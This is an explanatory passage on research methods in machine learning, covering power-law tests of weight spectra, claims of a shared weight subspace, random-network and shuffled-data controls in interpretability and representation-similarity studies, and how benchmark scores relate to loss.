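Released models are not good evidence of the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters, because developers often go far beyond it. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 released models. Among those that use all their parameters for every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

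## Surveys of the weights of many trained networks

Developers have published the weights of thousands of trained networks, so researchers can look for regularities without training any themselves. A survey of these networks can cover far more architectures, tasks and sizes than one laboratory could by training its own. However, researchers can't control how the published networks were trained, and many are slightly altered copies of one another. Surveys support the prominent claims that the layers of well-trained networks follow a power law and that different networks share a small set of directions in their weights.

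### The spectrum of a weight matrix

A layer that turns M input numbers into N output numbers has one weight for each input-output pair. These weights form a matrix, W, with N rows and M columns, which stretches some inputs more than others. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged. Swapping the rows and columns of W gives its transpose, Wᵀ. The eigenvalues of the product WᵀW are the squares of the stretching factors, here 9 and 1. A large layer has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, and their distribution is called its spectrum.

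Before training, a layer's weight matrix W is random, and random matrix theory predicts the eigenvalues of WᵀW. If W is large and square with independent entries, the largest eigenvalue is about four times the average, and training adds larger ones.

A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are much more common than in an exponential distribution. In a power-law tail, the density of eigenvalues of size x is proportional to x^(−α) above some cutoff. The share of tail values more than ten times the cutoff is then 10^(−(α−1)), which is 10 per cent if α is 2 and 1 per cent if α is 3. For an exponential tail with a typical scale equal to the cutoff, the share is about 0.01 per cent. This α is unrelated to the α in the five-constant loss formula.

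### Heavy tails and accuracy

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) compared the weight spectra of trained networks with those predicted for random matrices. In small or old networks, such as the digit reader LeNet5, a few large eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, which still looked random. In nearly every large modern network they examined, the spectrum had a heavy tail and no clear boundary between signal and noise. Martin and Mahoney interpreted the tail as a sign that training had created correlations at every scale, which in their view helps a network perform well on new data.

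They also found in an experiment that when they reduced the batch size of a small image classifier from 500 examples to 2, its spectrum changed gradually from random-like to heavy-tailed and its accuracy on new images rose. This is stronger evidence than a survey could provide that the training method affects the spectrum. It does not show that the spectrum affects accuracy, because the batch size could have changed each separately.

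The larger survey is Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*. They cite heavy tails in nearly every pretrained architecture studied, across almost 7,500 matrices, and fitted exponents that nearly all lie between 2 and 5. They then asked whether the weights alone could predict accuracy in more than 50 image classifiers from 15 architectures. For each network, they averaged the following quantity over the layers:

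α · log₁₀(largest eigenvalue)

Lower values of the measure correlated with higher accuracy in many series of related networks, such as the ResNets with between 10 and 152 layers. A measure that needs no test data would be useful for choosing between models, but this correlation is only indirect evidence for a power law. Accuracy usually rises with depth in such a series, so many other quantities that change with depth would also correlate with accuracy.

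The measure also mixes the exponent with the size of the weights. Martin and Mahoney argue that α times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue is roughly the logarithm of the sum of the squared weights. They derived this relation only for random matrices with exponents close to 1, and extended it to real networks because the two quantities rose together. The sum of squares can be calculated whatever the shape of a matrix's spectrum, and it also tracked accuracy, though less well. A plain average of the exponents was less reliable than the weighted average.

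*SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) presents a theory that combines statistical physics with measurements from real networks. In this theory, an exponent α of 2 marks ideal learning and appears to separate layers that generalise from layers that overfit. A power law with no upper limit has a finite average only when α is above 2. Martin and Hinrichs derived a second condition for ideal learning and found that it agreed well with α = 2, both in a three-layer network and in large published models. But they calculate both measures from the same spectrum, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast of accuracy would be.

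### How to test for a power-law distribution

Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman set out the standard test in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. It has four steps:

1. **Choose the cutoff.** For each possible cutoff x_min, fit a power law to the values above it. Find the largest gap between the fitted and observed shares of values below any given size. Keep the cutoff with the smallest such gap.
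2. **Estimate the exponent.** Use maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable.
3. **Test the fit by simulation.** Generate many artificial datasets that follow the fitted power law above the cutoff and resemble the real data below it. Repeat the first two steps on each. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that fit their own power law at least as badly as the real data fit theirs.
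4. **Compare rival distributions.** Fit an alternative, such as an exponential, to the same tail and calculate the ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give to the data. Then check whether the ratio is further from 1 than chance would explain.

The formula in the second step follows from the density of a power law, which is ((α − 1)/x_min) · (x/x_min)^(−α). For n tail values, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

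n ln((α − 1)/x_min) − α Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

where Σ means the sum over all n values. This is greatest where its derivative with respect to α is zero, which gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

If five eigenvalues are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6 times the cutoff, the logarithms of these ratios add up to 4.17 and the estimate of α is 2.20. Its standard error is about (α − 1)/√n, or 0.54. With 500 tail values, the standard error would be about 0.05.

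The simulation and the comparison are essential because the formula returns an exponent for any data. If the values really follow an exponential distribution, a large sample gives these estimates:

| Cutoff, in multiples of the exponential's scale | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.8 |

All three fitted exponents lie between 2 and 5, although the distribution has no heavy tail. Finding exponents in the same range is therefore poor evidence for a shared power law. Moving the cutoff outwards, as in the table, is a useful check, because the estimate would stay the same with a true power law.

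### Tests on eight layers

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, applied these methods to eight layers. Two were in small networks they had trained themselves, and six were the dense layers (in which every input connects to every output) of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG19. They used 2,500 artificial datasets for each test and rejected a power law if the p-value was below 0.05 or if a truncated power law, which falls off faster at the largest values, fitted significantly better.

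| Layer | Fitted α | p-value | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network, second layer | 2.51 | 0.0019 | Rejected |
| Small AlexNet, second convolutional layer | 2.14 | 0.96 | Not rejected |
| AlexNet, first dense layer | 2.29 | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second dense layer | 2.25 | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third dense layer | 3.02 | 0.999 | Not rejected |
| VGG19, first dense layer | 2.27 | 0.0011 | Rejected |
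| VGG19, second dense layer | 2.19 | 0.0007 | Rejected |
| VGG19, third dense layer | 2.07 | 0.059 | Rejected in favour of truncated version |

Only one of the six dense layers from the large networks passed the test for a pure power law. All eight exponents, including those of the six layers that failed, fall within the range that Martin and Mahoney reported.

VGG19's third dense layer has an exponent of 2.07, the closest to the supposedly ideal value of 2. When Thamm and colleagues measured the exponent separately in different parts of the tail, they got the equivalent of about 2 among intermediate eigenvalues and about 3 among the largest. The 2.07 is a compromise between these values, so its closeness to 2 is little evidence of whether the layer is at a critical point.

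Eight layers are a small sample, all from image classifiers, and the power law may have been rejected only because the matrices are finite. A finite matrix has a largest eigenvalue, so its spectrum can't follow an unlimited power law exactly, and a test on thousands of eigenvalues can detect even small departures. Martin and Mahoney had themselves described some tails as truncated. This explanation is compatible only with a weaker claim, that the tail is heavy and follows a power law over part of its length.

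### The exponent as a summary

A defender of the theory can also reply that α usefully summarizes a spectrum even if the spectrum is not a power law. Thamm and colleagues partly agree, calling the exponent a "heuristic tool" for comparing spectra. They also found that the directions with the largest eigenvalues differed most clearly from random ones, so the tail probably contains much of what these networks learned.

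Under this reply, the evidence has to show that a summary predicts accuracy better than simpler measures do, preferably on new networks of equal depth. The reply also gives little support to an exact critical value, because α depends on the cutoff when the spectrum is not a power law. Such shifts in α would undermine a boundary at exactly 2, though the rule that layers with a lower α tend to be better could still hold.

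A heavy tail is also not necessary for learning. Thamm and colleagues trained three versions of a small network to sort images into ten categories, varying how far the weights moved from their starting values. The version whose weights moved least kept an almost random spectrum but still classified 50.4 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The normal version scored 55.2 per cent. The version whose weights moved most had more large eigenvalues than the normal one but scored only 52.7 per cent. A peak in accuracy at an intermediate amount of weight change would explain this pattern better than a rule that heavier tails are always better.

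Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, fitted exponents to hundreds of published transformers. The average was 4.1 for versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 5.2 for versions of Llama 3 8B, a much more capable model from 2024. The Llama average is outside the range of 2 to 5, and the better model has the higher exponent. This counts against using a low α as a mark of quality across architectures, but it does not contradict the 2019 accuracy result, which compared related networks trained on the same data.

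### A shared subspace

Kaushik and colleagues' main claim is that networks with the same architecture converge on a small set of shared directions in their weights, largely regardless of the task, the data or the random starting values. They call this set a universal subspace.

Kaushik and colleagues use principal component analysis. If a layer has a million weights, each network's copy of that layer is a point in a million-dimensional space. The analysis finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the next, and so on. If 16 directions account for most of the variation, 16 coefficients per network and one shared copy of the directions can replace the million weights. For most of their collections, they analyse smaller pieces of each layer in a similar way.

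They report that the top 16 directions contain the majority of the variance in about 500 vision transformers, which classify images. A majority could be little more than half, so it is more informative to test whether a network still works after its weights are replaced with their approximation in the subspace spanned by these directions. Accuracy fell from 94.4 to 94.1 per cent for models that had helped to define the subspace, and from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent for models that had not.

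That is a good held-out result, and it could save a great deal of storage. Whether it supports a universal law depends on how the networks are related:

| Models | Number | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters for Mistral 7B | 500 | One frozen language model |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Listed as fine-tuned |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Described as fine-tuned |
| Llama 3 8B | 50 | Fine-tuned |
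| Flan-T5 | 8 | Fine-tuned |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Some from scratch, a few fine-tuned |
| Generators of 3D shapes | 20 | From scratch |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | From scratch |

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a new task. According to the paper's descriptions, fewer than 50 of these roughly 1,280 models started from random weights. A caption in an earlier version described the 500 vision transformers as randomly initialised, but the appendix lists them as fine-tuned, and many of their names include that of the same pretrained model, vit-base-patch16-224.

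### How a common starting point can produce the result

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Suppose several models start from the same weights, and fine-tuning changes each model by 5 per cent of the size of those weights, in unrelated directions. The starting weights then account for 1/(1 + 0.05²), or 99.75 per cent, of the total squared size of the models' weights. An analysis that didn't subtract the starting weights would show one dominant shared direction, even though the models had learned nothing in common during fine-tuning.

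Subtracting the average model would remove most of this effect. Unrelated changes of equal size in 500 models would then spread over 499 directions, and the top 16 would contain only about 3 per cent of the variance. A much higher share would be evidence that fine-tuning itself follows common directions. Kaushik and colleagues do subtract an average, but in their published algorithm they describe it as a mean "over all entries". Taken literally, this is a single number, and subtracting it would leave the common starting weights in place.

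Their analysis of the Mistral adapters avoids part of the problem, because the adapters do not include the base model's weights. They left out nine tasks, built the subspace from adapters for other tasks, and used it to approximate the adapters for those nine. When the subspace was built from 450 adapters, the approximations scored 72.3 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, close to the originals' 73.7. With 50 adapters they scored only 55.8, so a small sample of tasks was not enough to find all the directions that mattered.

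This is evidence that adapters for one model have a common structure, but all of them had to work with the same frozen network. Each adapter also consists of two matrices whose product changes the model, and many different pairs give the same product. Kaushik and colleagues analysed the two matrices separately. They acknowledge that their result describes the stored matrices and that analysing the product would avoid this ambiguity.

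There is also reason to expect that unrelated networks won't share directions in their raw weights, because swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, rearranges a network's weight matrices without changing its output. Two networks trained from different random weights could therefore learn the same function and still have matrices that look unrelated. Networks fine-tuned from the same model inherit its unit order, so their matrices line up from the start.

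### Networks trained from scratch

The nine ResNet-50 networks are a better test of universality because they started from random weights and learned from different datasets, including photographs, medical scans and faces. Kaushik and colleagues left out one network at a time, built the subspace from the other eight, and used it to approximate the one left out. When the subspace had enough directions to keep 80 per cent of the variance, the approximations of five networks averaged 77.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.0 per cent for the originals.

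However, the ResNet subspace is much smaller in scope than the one for transformers. A ResNet contains many small filters, or kernels, most of which cover either a 3 × 3 patch or a single point. Kaushik and colleagues treated each kernel separately, so a 3 × 3 kernel is a point in only nine dimensions. Single-point kernels, which hold about half of ResNet-50's weights, have one dimension, so the approximation loses nothing for them.

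If 3 × 3 kernels had no preferred patterns, keeping 80 per cent of their variance would take eight of the nine directions. The number of coefficients Kaushik and colleagues report suggests that far fewer were enough. So the networks probably favour similar small patterns, which agrees with older findings that image classifiers learn similar edge detectors in their first layer. But the result does not show that the networks combine more than a million kernels in similar ways. The StyleGAN2 test also used 3 × 3 kernels and has the same limitation.

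The 20 shape generators come closer to testing whole weight matrices because they are dense networks trained from scratch. The approximation raised their average error against the true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between models. The approximated shapes usually resembled the originals, but this is weaker support than the results for fine-tuned models.

The paper's theorems do not fill the gap. One shows that a shared subspace can be estimated more accurately from more models, but it assumes that the tasks have a compact common structure. Another shows that two networks trained on the same kind of data will develop similar subspaces if training selects the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. Kaushik and colleagues say that nobody has shown this condition holds for ordinary nonlinear networks.

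They also suggest that each architecture has an ideal subspace, which better-trained models approach more closely. They devised a score, based partly on the heavy-tail exponent α, to judge whether a collection of models is good enough to reveal this subspace. The ResNet collection had the lowest score, 0.018, yet its approximations worked well. They take this as support for the subspace, but it is equally evidence that the score does not predict how well the method will work. A low score could also be used to explain away a failure in a future test.

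### Counting related models

Related models add less information than their number suggests. If n measurements have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For 500 models, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 10, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 2. Adding another 500 models of the same kind would barely change either figure.

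A survey can easily count closely related networks as independent measurements. More than half of the GPT-2 models listed by Kaushik and colleagues come from a single developer, who named them after the same 16 software projects. The Llama average of 5.2 comes from 50 versions of what is largely one set of weights, so it is closer to one measurement than to 50. Martin and Mahoney's survey has a milder form of the problem, because its matrices include many layers from the same networks and its 50 or so classifiers all learned from the same image collection, ImageNet.

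Even different training methods do not guarantee independent results. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six different loss functions. They compared the changes in the weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Three methods produced almost the same change, with similarities of at least 0.97, so a survey that counted them as three separate confirmations would overstate its evidence. A fourth method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved the weights in a perpendicular direction and gave the most accurate model.

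Models with a common pretrained ancestor therefore do not all change in the same way during fine-tuning, so researchers need to measure how similar the models in their survey are. They could group models by ancestor, subtract the ancestor's weights from each model's, and report results within and between groups. To test whether a pattern is universal, they would then compare groups that started from different random weights, counting each group once, however many fine-tuned models it contains.

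## Comparisons with untrained networks and shuffled data

A survey of trained networks cannot show that training produced the patterns in them. For that, researchers need a control, a comparison case that lacks the supposed cause but is otherwise as similar as possible. Three kinds of control are common:

- An untrained network has the same architecture and inputs as the trained one, but random weights. A pattern that appears in both does not depend on what the network learned.
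- Shuffled data keep every measurement but break the links between them, for example by pairing each photograph with another photograph's caption. A similarity that survives shuffling comes from the size or general shape of the data.
- Synthetic data have a known answer, because the researcher generated them. They show how often a method finds a pattern that is absent and how often it misses one that is present.

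### Number neurons

In 2019, Khaled Nasr and colleagues reported that number-selective units had emerged in a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs. They showed the network images of 1 to 30 dots and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer. They classed 3,601 units, or 9.6 per cent, as selective for number. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it, much as some neurons in monkeys' brains do.

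The 336 images showed 16 different numbers of dots in three styles, with seven images for each combination. The styles varied the size, spacing and shape of the dots so that a unit could not pass as number-selective just by responding to, say, their total area. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) and showed no significant effect of style or of the interaction between style and number.

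Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with more images in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The share of selective units fell to about 2 per cent with 20 images per combination and to zero with 80. They then gave the same network random weights and ran the original test with seven images. In this untrained network, 12.8 per cent of the units counted as selective, more than in the trained one, and their response curves also resembled those of monkey neurons.

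Zhang and Wu blame the small number of images compared with the number of units, but this explanation is incomplete. If all 37,632 units were unresponsive, a test at the 1 per cent level should still find an effect of number in about 376 of them by chance. Nasr and colleagues found almost ten times as many. If the test's assumptions held, most of those units did respond to something that changes with number. A more likely weakness is that units had to show no significant effect of style, because failing to detect an effect doesn't prove that there is none. Seven images are too few to reveal a weak effect of style, so more units fail this condition as the number of images grows.

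Zhang and Wu trained another network specifically to name the number of objects, and about 60 per cent of its units still met the condition with 100 images per combination. But these units did not give the network an abstract concept of number. When Zhang and Wu increased the variation in object size by half, its accuracy was 95 per cent for single objects and only 36 per cent for groups of 30.

Other researchers treated the number-selective units in untrained networks as a discovery. At the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Jaeson Jang, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues suggested that such units could help explain why newborn animals can estimate numbers. KAIST, the South Korean university where they work, describes their 2021 paper as evidence that innate cognitive functions can emerge from a network's wiring without learning. The researchers made their untrained network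 by shuffling the weights of a trained one within each layer. This destroys the learned filters but keeps the weight values that training produced, so some trace of training may remain.

Nasr's team later compared trained and untrained versions of its own network in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*. Both contained number-selective units, but those in the untrained version mostly preferred the lowest or highest numbers, and their average responses varied more. So number-selective units can appear without training on objects, though training may make their preferences more balanced and their responses more consistent.

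### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. This result was an example of the look-elsewhere effect, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested.

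Several methods for explaining neural networks can give plausible results when the weights are random:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They can look just as sensible after someone has randomised the network's weights.
- Probes are simple classifiers that learn to read a property, such as a word's grammatical category, from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. They can be surprisingly accurate on random networks.
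- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components, find apparently meaningful components in random networks.
- Circuit discovery looks for a small part of a network that reproduces its behaviour, and causal abstraction matches internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Both can produce explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

Some of these failures are ordinary statistical errors, like the one in the salmon study. In others, the researcher claims more than the method measured. For example, a network with random weights still turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which patterns belong to nouns. The probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network learned it or uses it.

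The paper is mainly about how incompatible explanations often fit the same data equally well. In its example, two internal units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off B does not change the output, so A alone seems to explain the network, but switching off A gives equally good evidence for B. Preferring the smallest explanation does not help, because each consists of one unit. The solution is another intervention, setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which an explanation based on B alone cannot predict.

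*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. They would then report the remaining error, the uncertainty and a comparison with a null model. If the null model is a random network, they can apply the same method to B random networks and calculate

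p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048.

Three tests of probes, each using 100 random networks, show how much the baseline matters. In the first, probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. In the second, probes predicted grammatical categories, and only those on the middle layers beat probes on the random networks. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 0.38. By the final layers, the trained network was clearly better than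 the random ones.

The film-review result shows that doing better than guessing is poor evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the gap between trained and random networks grew in the later layers.

The paper describes many of the fixes proposed so far for these failures, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, as statistical remedies. This is its response to the objection that better methods will fix the failures without a new statistical framework. The paper also acknowledges that its framework is not suited to exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. Researchers using the framework could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, though readers could at least see the choice.

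### Sparse autoencoders and the structure of text

Tests of sparse autoencoders show that a network with random weights can still contain structure. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first using only a few active units at a time from a much larger set. These units are called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to one concept. There are too many latents to check by hand, so a language model writes a description of each one from examples of text that activate it. The model is then given text with some tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether the latent is active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

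Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they had redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. They also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so a repeated word gave the model a different input each time.

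For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores with noise were close to chance. The gap was wider for the smallest model. Earlier researchers had also found clear differences between trained and random versions of one-layer transformers and of networks trained on chess games. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a rare word often corresponds to a distinct concept, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

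A short calculation shows how structure can survive in a random network. Suppose an input x is a mixture of many features, of which only a few are active at once:

x = Dz + noise

Here z lists the strengths of the features and D mixes them into a smaller set of numbers. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives WDz plus altered noise. This changes how the features in z are mixed but not the features themselves, so a sparse autoencoder may still be able to separate them.

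Heap and colleagues tested this idea with synthetic data. With suitable settings, sparse autoencoders recovered the planted features almost perfectly from the inputs. After the data passed through a small random network, the outputs were fairly easy to describe with a few active latents, even when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may therefore create some of the apparent structure as well as preserve structure from their inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

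On this view, the sparse autoencoder may describe the random network correctly, but a high score is not evidence that the network has learned concepts. Heap and colleagues found that the range of tokens that activate each latent was a better sign of learning. In trained models, this range widened in later layers, as one would expect if the latents represented more abstract features. In random models, most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens.

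### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data or media. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, researchers give images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compare the resulting representations. A representation is the list of activations a layer produces for one input, and the length of this list is the layer's width.

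A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, researchers subtract the average representation and calculate the dot product of every pair of inputs, which is large when the network represents them similarly. For n inputs, this gives a table K with n rows and n columns. If L is the other network's table, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all the entries. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional, and one might expect it to be about 0 when the networks have nothing in common.

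Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that it can be much higher. Suppose both representations consist of independent random numbers with variance 1, and both have width d. The n diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself, are then about d in both tables. The other entries, nearly n² of them, have a typical size of only √d and random signs. Their products cancel on average, so the top of the fraction is about nd². The bottom is about nd² + n²d, which gives

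CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations would have a CKA of about 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Larger models are usually wider, so their representations can appear to converge even if they are unrelated.

Depth has a similar effect because deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks should match, so they often compare every pair and report the highest similarity. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

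### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by applying the whole analysis to shuffled data:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one network, using the same order for all its layers. Each image now has an unrelated caption, but the width, depth and activations of both networks are the same as before.
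3. Calculate the highest similarity again, and repeat with several hundred different shuffles.
4. Set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
5. Calculate the calibrated score, (observed score − τ)/(1 − τ), or use zero if the observed score is below τ.

For example, a pair of wide networks with an observed score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.81 would get a calibrated score of 0.21. A narrower pair with an observed score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45 would get 0.27, so calibration would reverse the ranking.

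In tests on synthetic data, calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5 per cent when the two representations were independent. The method detected a planted shared signal more often as the signal became stronger.

They then repeated the original experiment with 1,024 images and captions, comparing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models (204 pairs). The table gives the correlation between the language models' capability and their similarity to the vision models. A high value means that similarity rises steadily with capability.

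| Measure of similarity | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without the diagonal bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbours, 10 nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, 100 nearest | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last two rows use a simpler measure called mutual k-nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers list the k inputs that each network represents as most similar to it, then calculate the share that appears in both lists. With n inputs, unrelated networks would share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, regardless of their width. This is about 1 per cent when k = 10 and n is about 1,000, so calibration changes these scores little.

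Gröger and colleagues conclude that the evidence for global convergence, meaning that models agree more about the overall arrangement of the inputs as they become more capable, largely disappears. The remaining correlation of 0.45 for ordinary CKA is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs reuse the same 29 models. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled data on both kinds of measure.

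Agreement about neighbours remained significant and kept its trend. But a version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close inputs showed no reliable agreement. So the networks increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the original Platonic one.

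That description is fairer than the one in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical paper that takes the recalibration as a sign that the Platonic hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for representation. The agreement about neighbours is not spurious in this sense. Huh and colleagues also never relied heavily on CKA, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes them as finding only "a very weak trend" with it.

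The philosophical part of the hypothesis is harder to test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models have a similar structure but argues that representations cannot converge to the underlying reality, because that reality is not a representation. Calibration cannot settle this dispute, because two networks could have a similar structure for many reasons.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

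*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measures Gröger and colleagues compared differ in two ways. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why only the neighbour measure kept its trend.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances, so they compared minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, a program goes through the possible links from shortest to longest and adds each one that joins two groups not yet connected. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the measure is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

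After the same calibration, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with capability. You et al. conclude that convergence is global as well as local if one compares only which inputs are related, not how far apart they are.

However, the minimum spanning tree captures less global structure than this suggests. It always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, so at least half its links join nearest neighbours. This may partly explain why the tree and neighbour measures ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). Comparing only the links that join large clusters would test global agreement more strictly.

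You and colleagues also tested the effect of distance directly. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|ln(distance in one network / distance in the other)| / τ)

after putting the two networks' distances on a common scale. Here τ sets how much disagreement the measure tolerates. If two distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01.

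| τ | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule has to lower the raw scores, so the fall alone is not surprising. The scores' rise with capability also flattened, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. This supports the view that exact distances matter more than the difference between local and global structure.

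### Choosing a null model

In all these cases, the control narrowed a claim without leaving nothing of it. How far a claim should shrink depends on the null model, and researchers can reasonably disagree about which one to use because each preserves different things:

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights | Architecture and inputs | Everything the network learned |
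| Random weights with the trained mean and variance | The overall scale of the trained weights | Their arrangement |
| Trained weights shuffled within each layer | Every weight value | Their arrangement |
| Random layers after trained embeddings | What the network learned about single tokens | What the later layers learned |
| Shuffled pairs of inputs | Both trained networks and all their activations | The link between matching inputs |

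The choice of untrained network can change the result. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model's own starting weights did. They suspect that the scale of the weights is responsible. Training sets that scale, so a researcher could treat it either as part of what the network learned or as a confounder to control for.

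Shuffling pairs of inputs also cannot show that training made two networks similar. Untrained networks preserve some of the structure of their inputs, so two might pass the test if their inputs shared enough structure. When Gröger and colleagues fed the same random noise to unrelated random networks, the calibrated scores stayed at zero. But noise has no groups of related items, so photographs and captions could give a different result.

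The way the data are shuffled also matters. Suppose a collection contains 500 captioned pictures of birds and 500 of buildings. A full shuffle pairs many bird pictures with captions about buildings, so two networks could score higher on the real pairs than on the shuffled ones merely because both separate birds from buildings. To test whether both networks also represent the same birds as similar, a researcher would have to shuffle the captions separately within each group. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that grouped data need restricted shuffles of this kind.

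## Trends in benchmark scores across models and over time

Most people who use a language model care more about what it can do than about its loss. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. Benchmark scores usually improve as models get larger and as developers release new ones, but they follow simple laws less reliably than loss does.

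### From loss to test scores

A scaling law for loss describes an average over a huge number of tokens, so irregular progress on particular skills mostly cancels out. But a benchmark score depends on a few tokens in one kind of text. If ℓ is a model's total loss on the tokens of the correct answer, the model gives that answer with probability exp(−ℓ). Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that ℓ need not follow the average loss. Some documents are harder to predict than others, and the training text may contain nothing similar to the question.

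On a multiple-choice question, a model usually gets credit only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. If further training raises the probability of the correct option from 0.30 to 0.40 but raises that of a wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45, the model now gets the question wrong even though its loss on the correct answer has fallen. With four options, guessing earns about 25 per cent, and no model can exceed 100 per cent. If several small models all score 25 per cent, their scores can't be used to predict the model size at which improvement will begin.

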